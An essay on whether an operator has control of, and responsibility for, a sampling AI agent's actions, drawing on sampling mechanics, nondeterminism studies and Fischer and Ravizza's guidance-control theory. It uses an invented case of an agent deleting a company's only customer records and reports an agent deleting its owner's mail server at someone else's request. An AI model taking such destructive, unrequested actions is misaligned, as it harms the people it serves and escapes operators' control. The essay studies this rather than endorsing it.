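# What Counts as a Human Controlling a Stochastic AI Agent's Actions

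## How a sampling AI agent acts, and the kinds of responsibility at stake

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. People use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain servers, often without watching each step. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, define such systems as "capable and permitted to undertake complex actions with little supervision". An agent's operator is the person who instructs, deploys or supervises it in use. The developer, who built it, is usually somebody else.

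A sampling AI agent picks its actions partly at random, so the same instruction from its operator can end harmlessly one day and badly the next. Moral philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for an outcome only if they had control over it. So it matters for blame whether the operator controls what the agent does, and what sort of control blame requires.

### From instruction to action

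A language model produces a command one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The random numbers that determine these draws are the sampling noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) treats this noise as a variable separate from anything the model computes.

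Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small case. A customer-support agent can look up an order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request, and the model gives these options scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (The name of a real tool takes up several tokens; the example pretends each is one.) The probability of option *i*, with score $z_i$, is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

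where *T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The scores stay the same and only *T* changes:

| Option | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The sampler draws by laying the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and generating a random number in that range. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637. It denies the request if the number is above 0.981, which happens about one time in fifty.

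A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely options before the draw. The sampler keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With *p* at 0.8 and the temperature at 1, only looking up and escalating remain, with probabilities of about 0.76 and 0.24, so a denial is impossible.

The random numbers come from a fixed procedure that starts from a value called the seed. If the seed, model, text, settings and arithmetic are all the same, the random draws and the whole output will be the same too. The process can therefore be fully determined and still be unpredictable to the operator, who does not usually choose the seed or know what it will produce.

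Sampling differences matter mainly because an agent's output is carried out as actions. Surrounding software interprets the model's finished text as an action, executes it, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates again, and this loop repeats until the agent stops. One different token early on can change a command and its result, and so change the input to every later step. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. On a server, the commands to clear a cache folder and to clear the folder above it may differ by only a few characters.

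### Why temperature zero does not settle it

In most deployed systems, the same request can produce different outputs even when the temperature is set to zero and there is no sampling. The sampling formula would divide by zero at that setting, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead.

The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a much-cited analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the changes in order mainly to servers processing several users' requests together in a batch. The batch's size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order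 in which the chip adds numbers. This shifts the last digits of the tokens' scores, which is enough to swap the top two tokens when they are nearly tied.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the low-level routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. In a separate speed test, a job that took 26 seconds on standard software took 42 seconds on the best deterministic version.

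*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt such routines, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes temperature-zero variation in production systems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the type or number of chips also changed the answers, though storing numbers at higher precision greatly reduced this variation. No model setting can remove the variation that comes from an agent's environment, where files change, websites go down and other people edit the same database.

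The best measurements of how much agents vary between runs come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). The researchers ran coding agents built on three open models through 500 software-repair tasks, ten times per configuration, for a total of 60,000 runs. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks depending on the run, and this spread was no smaller than with ordinary sampling. Paired runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then tried a different solution in each.

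One agent, sampling normally, succeeded on 34.4% of attempts at individual tasks. Given five tries, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times. So for more than a third of the tasks, five identical requests would produce both successes and failures. The strongest of the three models was more consistent (76.2% and 49.1%), and models have improved a good deal since. These figures measure task failure rather than damage, but the variation between runs is still relevant. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found similar variation in web agents, where two runs can have almost the same overall success rate but differ in which tasks succeed. An operator may therefore know an agent's success rate well and still be unable to predict what the next run will do.

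### Mara and the customer records

The following case and its numbers are invented. Mara looks after a small company's server. Its disk is nearly full, so she asks an agent to free some space. The disk also holds the only copy of the company's customer records.

She could give the agent either of two instructions. Instruction A is brief and just asks for more free space. Instruction B is careful: it spells out what the agent may remove and tells it to leave alone anything that has no other copy. With the same agent, the same server and the same files, the outcomes are as follows:

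| Instruction | Runs that delete the records | Per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 2% | 20 |
| B (careful) | 0.1% | 1 |

Mara uses A. The agent deletes the records.

Real cases are messier than Mara's. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. In Mara's case, only she instructs the agent. Her instruction was ordinary, and 98 times in 100 it would have done no harm.

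We can also simplify by treating the whole run as a single draw of a random number between 0 and 1, with the records lost under A if the number lands in a region of total length 0.02. A real run contains hundreds or thousands of draws, with results from the server coming back in between. The 2% is the total probability of all the paths through those draws that end in the deletion, and it includes any variation from the arithmetic. The simplification leaves out the time between the first command and the one that deletes the records, when somebody watching might have stopped the agent.

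### Four ways of being responsible

Whether Mara is responsible depends on what "responsible" means, and people who disagree about AI agents are often using the word in different senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses, adapted from a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Mara's instruction, the model, the files on the disk and the unlucky draw together suffice for the loss, but without the instruction the rest do not, so Mara is a cause. This test is easy to meet. The draw is also a cause, and so, presumably, is whoever decided that one copy of the records was enough.

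Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. If Mara's job is to look after the server, she probably had a duty to keep the records safe before anything went wrong. Porter and colleagues add that such duties should be achievable, and they call it unrealistic to expect a human to take over a self-driving car instantly. A duty to read every command an agent runs, at the speed it runs them, might also be unachievable.

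Legal liability means being open to a legal sanction, such as having to pay compensation. Porter and colleagues say liability requires causal responsibility, but *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), which has some of the same authors, points out that a person can bear vicarious responsibility without having contributed causally. On the second view, the company might owe its customers something whatever we conclude about Mara.

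Moral responsibility is the sense of responsibility in which people deserve blame or praise. In this scheme, it means that an outcome is attributable to a person as its author and that the person is liable to moral sanction for it. Porter and colleagues allow that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but they hold that it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility because it cannot choose to act otherwise. That leaves the humans, and the difficulty in holding them responsible is whether they control what the agent does.

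### The responsibility gap

One well-known line of argument concludes that sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave it its name. Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only if they have control, "in a suitable sense", over their behaviour and its consequences. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. (The phrase comes from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, whose own account rests on guidance control: roughly, actually steering what happens through a process that responds to reasons.)
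2. With an ordinary machine, the operator gets this control from the manual, which specifies what the machine will do. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Without that prediction, neither has enough control over what the machine does. *This is the control premise.*
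5. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, which leaves society with the responsibility gap. The argument mostly does not distinguish moral from legal responsibility, and it is stronger for moral responsibility, since the law can hold people liable for things they did not control.

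The third step does not fit Mara's case as it stands. Matthias was writing about lifts that keep adjusting to a building's traffic and a Mars vehicle that learns from the terrain it crosses, whereas a language model's weights are normally fixed while it is in use. Its behaviour is hard to predict for other reasons, including sampling, but sampling leaves the overall rate predictable. Matthias considers a similar point in a footnote and rejects it. He argues that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors, so it does not usefully answer the question of responsibility.

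That seems too quick, given another of the paper's footnotes. Matthias says that a man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is fully responsible, because everyone knows what candles may do. But the man knew only the range of things that could happen, not that this candle would burn down his house that evening. If that is enough for control over the candle, Matthias needs a further reason why knowing the range of things an agent could do, and even the odds, is not enough for control over the agent.

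Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about war, using the case of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

1. A just war requires that somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The candidates are the programmers, the officer who sent the machine into action, and the machine.
3. Unless they were negligent, it is not the programmers. They may have disclosed the risk, and an autonomous machine by its nature makes choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
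4. It is not the officer. Orders influence an autonomous machine without determining what it does, so the officer does not control its decisions. *This is the control premise again.*
5. It is not the machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" only meant that a weapon's behaviour is somewhat unpredictable, using one would be like firing long-range artillery. Some shells land in the wrong place, but the officer accepts that risk in deciding to fire and stays responsible. "Mere randomness provides no support for a claim to autonomy", Sparrow writes. By this reasoning, if only a 2% draw separates Mara from the deletion, she stays responsible too. She could be excused only if the agent *chose*, in some fuller sense, to delete the records. Perhaps it did, but random sampling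 would not make the deletion its choice.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the control premise from both papers to today's agents, and says that users, developers, deployers and third parties all "lack complete control" of what an agent does on its own. That is surely right, but the argument needs a stronger claim, because a driver on a wet road also lacks complete control of the car and can still have enough control to be responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) maps replies to the gap, which range from the view that it can never close to the view that existing institutions can cope. But before asking how to fill a gap in Mara's case, we need to know whether there is one, and that depends on what control requires.

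There are at least three ways to test whether Mara controlled the deletion. A variance-based test measures her control by how much of the variation in outcomes is due to her. A counterfactual test checks whether this deletion would have occurred had she acted differently, for instance by giving instruction B. An intervention-based test examines what changes in the agent's behaviour, or in its probabilities, when she sets something or steps in. These tests can give different results.

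## Guidance control: the compatibilist account

To choose between these tests, we need an account of the control that moral responsibility requires. The best developed one comes from the free will debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), many regard John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory as the "gold standard" for the compatibilist side.

Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely even if causal determinism is true, that is, even if the distant past and the laws of nature together leave only one way for events to unfold. Since philosophers typically think moral responsibility requires free will, compatibilists usually also hold that people can deserve praise and blame in a deterministic world. Their opponents, the incompatibilists, have a short argument against them:

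1. People act of their own free will only if they could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody can do anything other than what they actually do.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody acts of their own free will.

Earlier compatibilists attacked step 2 by arguing that "she could have done otherwise" only means "she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to", which can be true in a deterministic world. But suppose that Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she couldn't have wanted to, so she couldn't have done otherwise. According to the encyclopedia, counterexamples like this are decisive. Some compatibilists still defend the ability to do otherwise with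 more careful definitions, but in 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked step 1 instead.

### Frankfurt's argument

Frankfurt argued against the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza (1992) also argue against it in *The Inevitable*, using a case they call "Assassin". Sam dislikes the mayor's liberal policies and coolly decides to kill him. He tells his friend Jack, who likes the plan but worries that Sam might waver. Jack secretly puts a device in Sam's brain. If Sam shows any sign of backing out, Jack will use the device to make him decide to shoot and act on that decision. Sam never wavers. He shoots the mayor for his own reasons, and the device does nothing except monitor his brain.

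Sam is surely to blame, yet he could not have done otherwise. If that is right, the principle is false. Sam would have an excuse if the device had taken over, but it stayed idle, and he acted exactly as he would have without it. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility depends on the actual sequence of events that led to the action.

Peter van Inwagen would defend the principle by saying that this particular killing was avoidable, because a killing produced by the device would have had different causes and so would have been a different event. Sam could not avoid the general fact that the mayor is killed one way or another, but van Inwagen denies that Sam is responsible for that fact. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, replies with a parallel case in which a surgeon's computer is ready to make a man vote for Reagan. He doubts that different causes always make a different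 event. If the Japanese emperor had ordered the attack on Pearl Harbor in different words, it would arguably have been the same attack. Fischer adds that even if the computer would have produced a different event, the voter would not have been in control of it, since his own reasoning would have played no part.

This last point seems stronger. You can't use an alternative in which somebody else takes over your brain, so it is hard to see how its existence could make you responsible. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, calls such alternatives mere "flickers of freedom". The dispute is unresolved, though, and everything that follows is more attractive to people who agree that Sam is to blame.

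### Two kinds of control

Responsibility might require some other kind of control even if it doesn't require the power to do otherwise. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) describes a driver who wants to turn right and guides the car to the right. In an ordinary car, the driver could have gone left instead. Fischer then supposes that the steering is broken and the driver doesn't know it. Any attempt to go another way would send the car to the right, along exactly the path it actually takes. But the driver makes no such attempt, so the fault never affects the steering.

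The driver of the broken car has guidance control, which means actually steering what happens, but lacks regulative control, the power to make the car go differently. Because we usually have both, we can easily assume that responsibility depends on the power to do otherwise.

In a variant, the steering works but the car has dual controls. A driving instructor would force the car to the right if the learner showed any inclination to go elsewhere. The learner turns right unprompted and the instructor does nothing, so the learner guides the car. (A human supervisor who stands ready to override an AI agent is in the instructor's seat.)

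Guidance requires more than causation, since a driver who sneezes and jerks the wheel causes the car to go right without guiding it there. Fischer concedes that broken steering does not remove every alternative, because the driver could still have decided to go left and tried. Frankfurt's cases therefore put the device in the brain, where it can intervene before the agent makes such a decision.

Fischer holds that guidance control is all the control that moral responsibility requires, though responsibility also has a knowledge condition. He calls this position semicompatibilism, the view that determinism is compatible with responsibility whether or not it takes away the power to do otherwise. He also wants the account to hold if determinism is false. If physicists found that the laws of nature carry probabilities of 99% rather than 100%, he thinks this should not change our view of ourselves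 as responsible.

### Responding to reasons

On this theory, people have guidance control of an action when the mechanism that produces it is their own and is moderately reasons-responsive. A mechanism here is the way an action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or habit.

On this account, the mechanism that produces the action must be responsive to reasons. Assassin shows why this requirement cannot apply to the whole person. Suppose somebody had offered Sam a fortune to spare the mayor. Sam might have been tempted, but then Jack would have used the device and Sam would have fired anyway. With the device in place, no reason could have stopped him. But his ordinary deliberation, which produced the shot, might well have responded to the money. So the test is whether the person would act differently if the same kind of mechanism operated but the reasons were different.

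Responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to turn them into choices and actions. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz when she hears that her mother has been badly hurt. She says she ought to go and help but carries on dancing, so she is receptive to the reason without reacting to it.

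Responsibility does not require strong responsiveness. A mechanism is strongly responsive if, given a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise it, choose accordingly and act on the choice. This standard is too high because Matilda fails it, as does everyone who knowingly does wrong, and it would be odd to excuse wrongdoing because it was done knowingly.

A mechanism is weakly responsive if, in at least one possible scenario with the same laws of nature and the same kind of mechanism, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. This standard is too low. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 and would see that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was. The mechanism is weakly responsive because there is a scenario in which the buyer refuses the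 ticket, but the buyer's pattern of judgments about price makes no sense.

Moderate responsiveness sets a higher standard for recognising reasons than for reacting to them. The person must recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise across a range of scenarios, in an understandable pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. But the person needs to react to such a reason in only one scenario. Matilda meets the standard if she generally recognises other reasons to leave the dance floor and a big enough bribe would get her to leave. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which applies the theory to machines, lists excusing conditions including potent drugs, brain lesions, phobias and coercive threats.

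### Whose mechanism it is

A manipulator could install a perfectly responsive mechanism in someone's head. In Alfred Mele's example, brainwashers work on Beth while she sleeps and turn her into a near psychological duplicate of Ann. The next day Beth acts on her new values much as Ann would, but she does not seem free in the way Ann is. To handle such cases, Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism be the person's own.

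People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They come to see that their choices have effects in the world, and they accept that others may fairly resent or praise them for what they do. They must also reach these beliefs in an appropriate way, not through trickery or brainwashing. Beth has never taken responsibility for her new values in this way. Ownership therefore depends on a person's history as well as their state of mind when they act.

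The ownership condition faces two difficulties. First, the manipulators might also install the beliefs by which Beth takes responsibility, and Derk Pereboom argues that such manipulation is not relevantly different from an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. Fischer replies that people in Pereboom's manipulation cases can be morally responsible without being blameworthy, but this gives up some of the protection that ownership was supposed to provide. Second, people who never see themselves as fair targets of blame would seem to escape responsibility, even though we often blame people partly for refusing to see themselves that way. Fischer defends the condition but says he could drop it if necessary without losing his main claims.

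### From movements to consequences

We hold people responsible for more than their own movements. Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Responsibility for Consequences*, mention the oil tanker Exxon Valdez. Its captain was presumably responsible for how he steered, but we mostly care about the oil slick.

Fischer's 1997 account of consequences has an inner stage, which leads to the bodily movement, and an outer stage, which leads from the movement to an event in the world. Suppose that a person moves in way $B$ through a mechanism of type $M$, and the movement causes a consequence $C$ through a process of type $P$. The sequence is responsive if and only if there is some other way of moving, $B^*$, that meets both of these conditions:

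1. *Inner stage.* There is a possible scenario in which a mechanism of type $M$ operates, the person has reason to move in way $B^*$, and the person does so.
2. *Outer stage.* If the person moved in way $B^*$, a process of type $P$ occurred, and every triggering event that did not actually occur stayed absent, then $C$ would not occur.

A triggering event is one that would start a causal chain leading to $C$. Lightning that burns down a house is an example, even though earlier events in the atmosphere led to it. Fischer calls the definition an approximation. The inner stage as written captures only weak responsiveness, so we have to add the understandable pattern of recognition that moderate responsiveness requires. *The Inevitable* gave an earlier version that required only weak responsiveness.

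The same alternative movement must pass both stages. There must be something Sam's deliberation could have led him to do, such as not pulling the trigger, that would have left the mayor alive. It is not enough that Sam might have responded to reasons by shooting with his other hand, and that the mayor would have lived if Sam had stayed at home asleep.

The clause about triggering events deals with backups. Suppose that Jack, instead of using a brain device, had waited across the street with a rifle, ready to shoot the mayor if Sam did not. Sam shoots, so Jack never does. Under the clause, when we imagine Sam lowering his gun, we still assume that Jack doesn't shoot. The mayor then lives, and Sam has guidance control of the death. Without the clause, Jack would fire in the imagined case and the mayor would die anyway, so Sam's shot would seem to make no difference.

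In Fischer and Ravizza's case "Missile", Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan is too close to send it clear of the city, but she has a weapon that can deflect it to a less populated part, and she uses it.

Joan is not responsible for the fact that Washington is bombed. Her deliberation responds to reasons, so the inner stage is satisfied, but the outer stage fails because the missile lands somewhere in Washington whatever she does. We cannot assume that Elizabeth's launch is absent, as we did with Jack's rifle shot, because the launch really happened. Joan can, however, be responsible for the narrower fact that the bomb hits this district and not another, because this district would have been safe if she had done nothing. Whether somebody has guidance control of an outcome can therefore depend on how we describe the outcome.

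Two simpler theories each get one of these cases wrong. Robert Heinaman proposed that people are responsible for a state of affairs if they knowingly and intentionally do something that at least partly explains it. This correctly makes Sam responsible, but it also makes Joan responsible for the bombing of Washington, because her action helps to explain why the city was hit where it was, and so why it was hit somewhere. Van Inwagen's requirement that the person could have prevented the outcome implies that neither is responsible, which is right for Joan but wrong for Sam. The two-stage account distinguishes them even though neither could have prevented the general outcome.

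The account needs an amendment for outcomes with several sufficient causes. Suppose Charlie and Betty, each unaware of the other, shoot the president at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed her. Betty's shot actually occurred, so the rule about triggering events does not exclude it when we ask what would have happened if Charlie had not fired. The president would still have died, so Charlie would not control her death, and by the same reasoning neither would Betty. Fischer and Ravizza therefore suggest that we "bracket" the other person's shot when two complete causal sequences operate at once. Bracketing does not help Joan's critics, because she redirects Elizabeth's missile and does not start a second sequence of her own.

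### Failing to act

Fischer extends the account to omissions, where the puzzle about alternatives is harder. In "Sloth", John sees a child struggling in the sea. He thinks he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered and walks on. He doesn't know that the child is about to drown and would die even if he jumped in. "Shark" is the same except that the child would survive longer, and sharks would eat John before he got there. Fischer thinks John is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save the child. This suggests that we are responsible for not doing something only if we could have done it.

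Frankfurt replied with another version. This time there are no sharks, but if John had even begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have stopped him. He never considers it, so the desire never arises. John is still unable to save the child, but now he seems responsible for failing to.

Both judgements follow from the two stages. For an omission, Fischer looks at the mechanism behind what the person does instead, which in John's case is walking along the beach. This mechanism responds to reasons in every version. In Sloth and Shark the outer stage fails, because the child would have drowned whatever John did with his body. The outer stage succeeds in Frankfurt's version, because the child would have lived if John had swum out. The irresistible desire would have stopped him from doing so, but it was not part of the mechanism that actually operated.

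Shark is somewhat hard to fit with the idea of a triggering event, however. The sharks' attack on John never happens. If it counted as a triggering event, we would have to hold its absence fixed, and then John would have reached the child and would be responsible. To get Fischer's answer, we have to say that the attack would block a rescue rather than start a drowning. That distinction is reasonable, but the definition doesn't include it.

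In a pair of cases from Alison McIntyre, a forest ranger has a duty to start a backfire to burn the timber in the path of an approaching fire, but out of laziness does nothing. In the first case, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet. In the second, the equipment works, but a neurologist is secretly ready to stop the ranger from deciding to act. The ranger could not have started the backfire in either case, but seems responsible for the spread of the fire only in the second.

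McIntyre nevertheless thinks Fischer's account assigns responsibility too readily. She imagines a guest who politely declines a dish of fried crickets. To accept, the guest would have had to look at them more closely, and the revulsion this caused would have made eating them impossible. On Fischer's account, the guest is responsible for not eating the crickets because the revulsion never arose. McIntyre says this is suspiciously like arguing that people could have done something because they could have done it if nothing had stopped them. Fischer replies that he isn't claiming the guest could have eaten the crickets. He leaves the revulsion out only when examining the process that actually led to the refusal. This seems a good answer to McIntyre's objection, but it won't persuade anyone who simply thinks the guest isn't responsible.

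### Objections to moderate responsiveness

Moderate responsiveness requires a reaction in only one scenario. Fischer and Ravizza justify this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece," meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. Several critics, including Mele and Michael McKenna, find this hard to believe.

In one example, Brown is addicted to a very pleasant drug called Plezu and would refuse it only for some exceptionally strong reason. Fischer and Ravizza say that such a reason would give him more energy or focus, so a different mechanism would be operating. McKenna answers that there is no basis for this. It seems natural to say that the same mechanism operates in both cases and reacts only to strong reasons.

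Suppose we blame Brown for taking the drug despite a good ordinary reason not to. The evidence that he could react to reasons is that he would have reacted to a different, much more dramatic reason, which nobody gave him. McKenna argues that the same irony applies to wrongdoers generally if determinism is true, because they did not react to the reason for which we blame them, and with the same past they never would.

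Ishtiyaque Haji handles addiction by identifying a mechanism by the desire that leads to the action, the motivations behind that desire, and the person's values. An addict's desire then counts as a different sort of mechanism from an ordinary desire, and one that is not responsive enough to reasons. Fischer says he could keep the rest of his theory while giving up the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to act differently can react to any. That seems better, but he would then have to say how many reasons, or how ordinary a reason, a person must be able to react to.

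Todd and Tognazzini object with a case in which someone cannot recognise a particular reason. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, cannot see that yours is a reason not to slap you. He recognises many reasons and sometimes acts on them, so his mechanism seems moderately responsive. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see.

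Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony's pattern of recognition is too odd to count as understandable. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he recognizes that her pain matters. Another possible reply is that nobody could be blind to one person's pain while seeing everyone else's. Todd and Tognazzini find this fairly plausible, but the objection still applies if Tony is blind to a whole type of reason, such as pain, and the only reason not to act is of that type.

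They prefer to add a condition that the person recognises the reason in at least one scenario with the same mechanism and the same reason. This modest change seems right, because someone may have good judgement in general and still be unable to recognise the one consideration that mattered in a particular case.

A further objection is that a mechanism can be responsive to reasons and the person's own without this amounting to guidance. In one example, a woman prone to akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) has an "anti-akrasia chip" fitted. When she is about to give in to temptation, the chip makes her do what she has judged best. She knows how it works and fully accepts its results as her own actions. One evening she judges that she should refuse another drink, her resolve fails, and the chip produces the refusal. The process responds to her reasons and she has taken responsibility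 for it, but it may seem that the chip guided her and she did not guide herself.

Defenders of the theory could insist that she did guide the refusal, since it followed her own judgement through a process she had adopted. People similarly use alarm clocks and promises to friends to manage themselves, but someone who sets an alarm still has to get out of bed herself. Alternatively, defenders could say that she is responsible for the refusal because she chose to have the chip fitted, even though she did not guide it at the moment of action. This seems more plausible, but they would then have to concede that responsiveness and ownership are not enough for guidance.

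Much of this depends on when two mechanisms, or two outer processes, are of the same type, and there is no agreed rule for deciding that. Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no explicit theory and rely on clear cases, such as the difference between deliberation and direct stimulation of the brain. They say the theory's vagueness matches that of its subject if we are unsure about responsibility in just those cases where we are unsure about the type of process.

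That is a fair defence if the unclear cases are rare. It is less convincing when the answer to a specific objection, as with Brown, depends on counting two mechanisms where a critic counts one. Carolina Sartorio avoids mechanisms by treating the absence of reasons as one of an action's actual causes. On her view, Sam shot the mayor partly because nobody gave him a good enough reason not to. But her proposal concerns the sources of a person's behaviour, and for Fischer's outer stage we still have to say what counts as the same type of process. That is not obvious when the process runs through an AI agent that draws its actions at random.

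## Applying guidance control to an agent that samples

Fischer and Ravizza's cases involve guns and missiles, which do not select anything, whereas Mara's agent selects which files to remove, partly at random. Whether she has guidance control of the deletion depends first on where the agent belongs in their account.

One option is to place the agent in the outer process, between what a person does and the consequence. Mara deliberates and types instruction A, and the model, the sampler and the server then produce the result, much as the gun and the bullet do for Sam. On this reading, only Mara has to respond to reasons. The agent just has to be sensitive to what she types, so that different words would have led to a different result.

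The other option is to treat Mara and the agent together as the mechanism that produces the deletion. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven take this view in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They draw on philosophers who think the human mind extends beyond the brain, and they suggest that an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. On this view, the person and the machine must respond to reasons as a unit.

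The two readings can give different results. Suppose an agent is so careful that it deletes the records in only 0.1% of runs, whichever instruction Mara gives it. Her choice then has no effect on the chance of deletion, so the outer process is insensitive to it, but the joint mechanism responds very well to the fact that no other copy exists. Now suppose the agent checks nothing and follows instructions to the letter. What Mara types then closely determines the outcome, but the joint mechanism responds to a missing backup only if she thinks of it herself.

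The outer-process reading suits the literal agent, and the joint reading becomes more natural as operators leave more of the choosing to the machine. But the joint reading does not fit everything its defenders say. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven remark that if you settle an important matter by tossing a coin, you know you are relying on a random procedure and cannot blame it for the result. That seems right, but a coin does not respond to reasons, so if you are accountable for the result, it must be because your decision to toss the coin responded to reasons. Mara's decision to use the agent might make her accountable in the same way, provided she knew what she was relying on.

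### Tracking

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, tracing and tracking. Tracing requires that somebody understand the system and their own responsibility for it. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate the person from the effect.

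The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final. While you are making coffee, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, and turn off the television, sure that he has won. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. For Nozick, you know something only if you would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

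A system under meaningful human control has to respond to both the relevant facts and the relevant people's reasons. It can perform well without responding to either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had it. The classifier gave good results, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent might leave Mara's records alone only because somebody edited them last week. That agent would delete something older even if it were the only copy.

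Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury follows the temperature and ignores the humidity. They also mention a thermometer that changes at random as an example of a system that nobody could properly understand. The random thermometer looks at least as much like an example of failed tracking. Such failure is a matter of degree, since a thermometer whose reading fluctuates by half a degree still follows the temperature.

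Read literally, tracking is stricter than the theory it adapts. Fischer compares Nozick's notion of tracking to strong responsiveness, which he considers too much to ask of the people we blame. The stricter standard makes sense as a design goal, since designers want a system that reliably responds to reasons, but it makes less sense as a condition on blame. An operator who carelessly chose an agent that responds badly to reasons should not escape blame because the agent responds badly. A system's failure to meet the tracking condition is therefore better evidence that somebody set it up badly than that nobody is responsible.

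### Doing otherwise by chance

Weak responsiveness requires only one scenario in which a person has a reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Without the requirement to act for that reason, almost any sampling agent would pass. Ordinary sampling gives every token some probability, so it gives some probability to every command that tokens can spell. Whatever reason we imagine, the agent happens to do what it favours in some possible run. A coin would pass too, because you could have a reason to stay at home and the coin could land on the side that means staying.

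A cutoff such as top-p makes some actions impossible, but this doesn't help much, because an agent's responsiveness would then depend on a sampler setting that has nothing to do with reasons.

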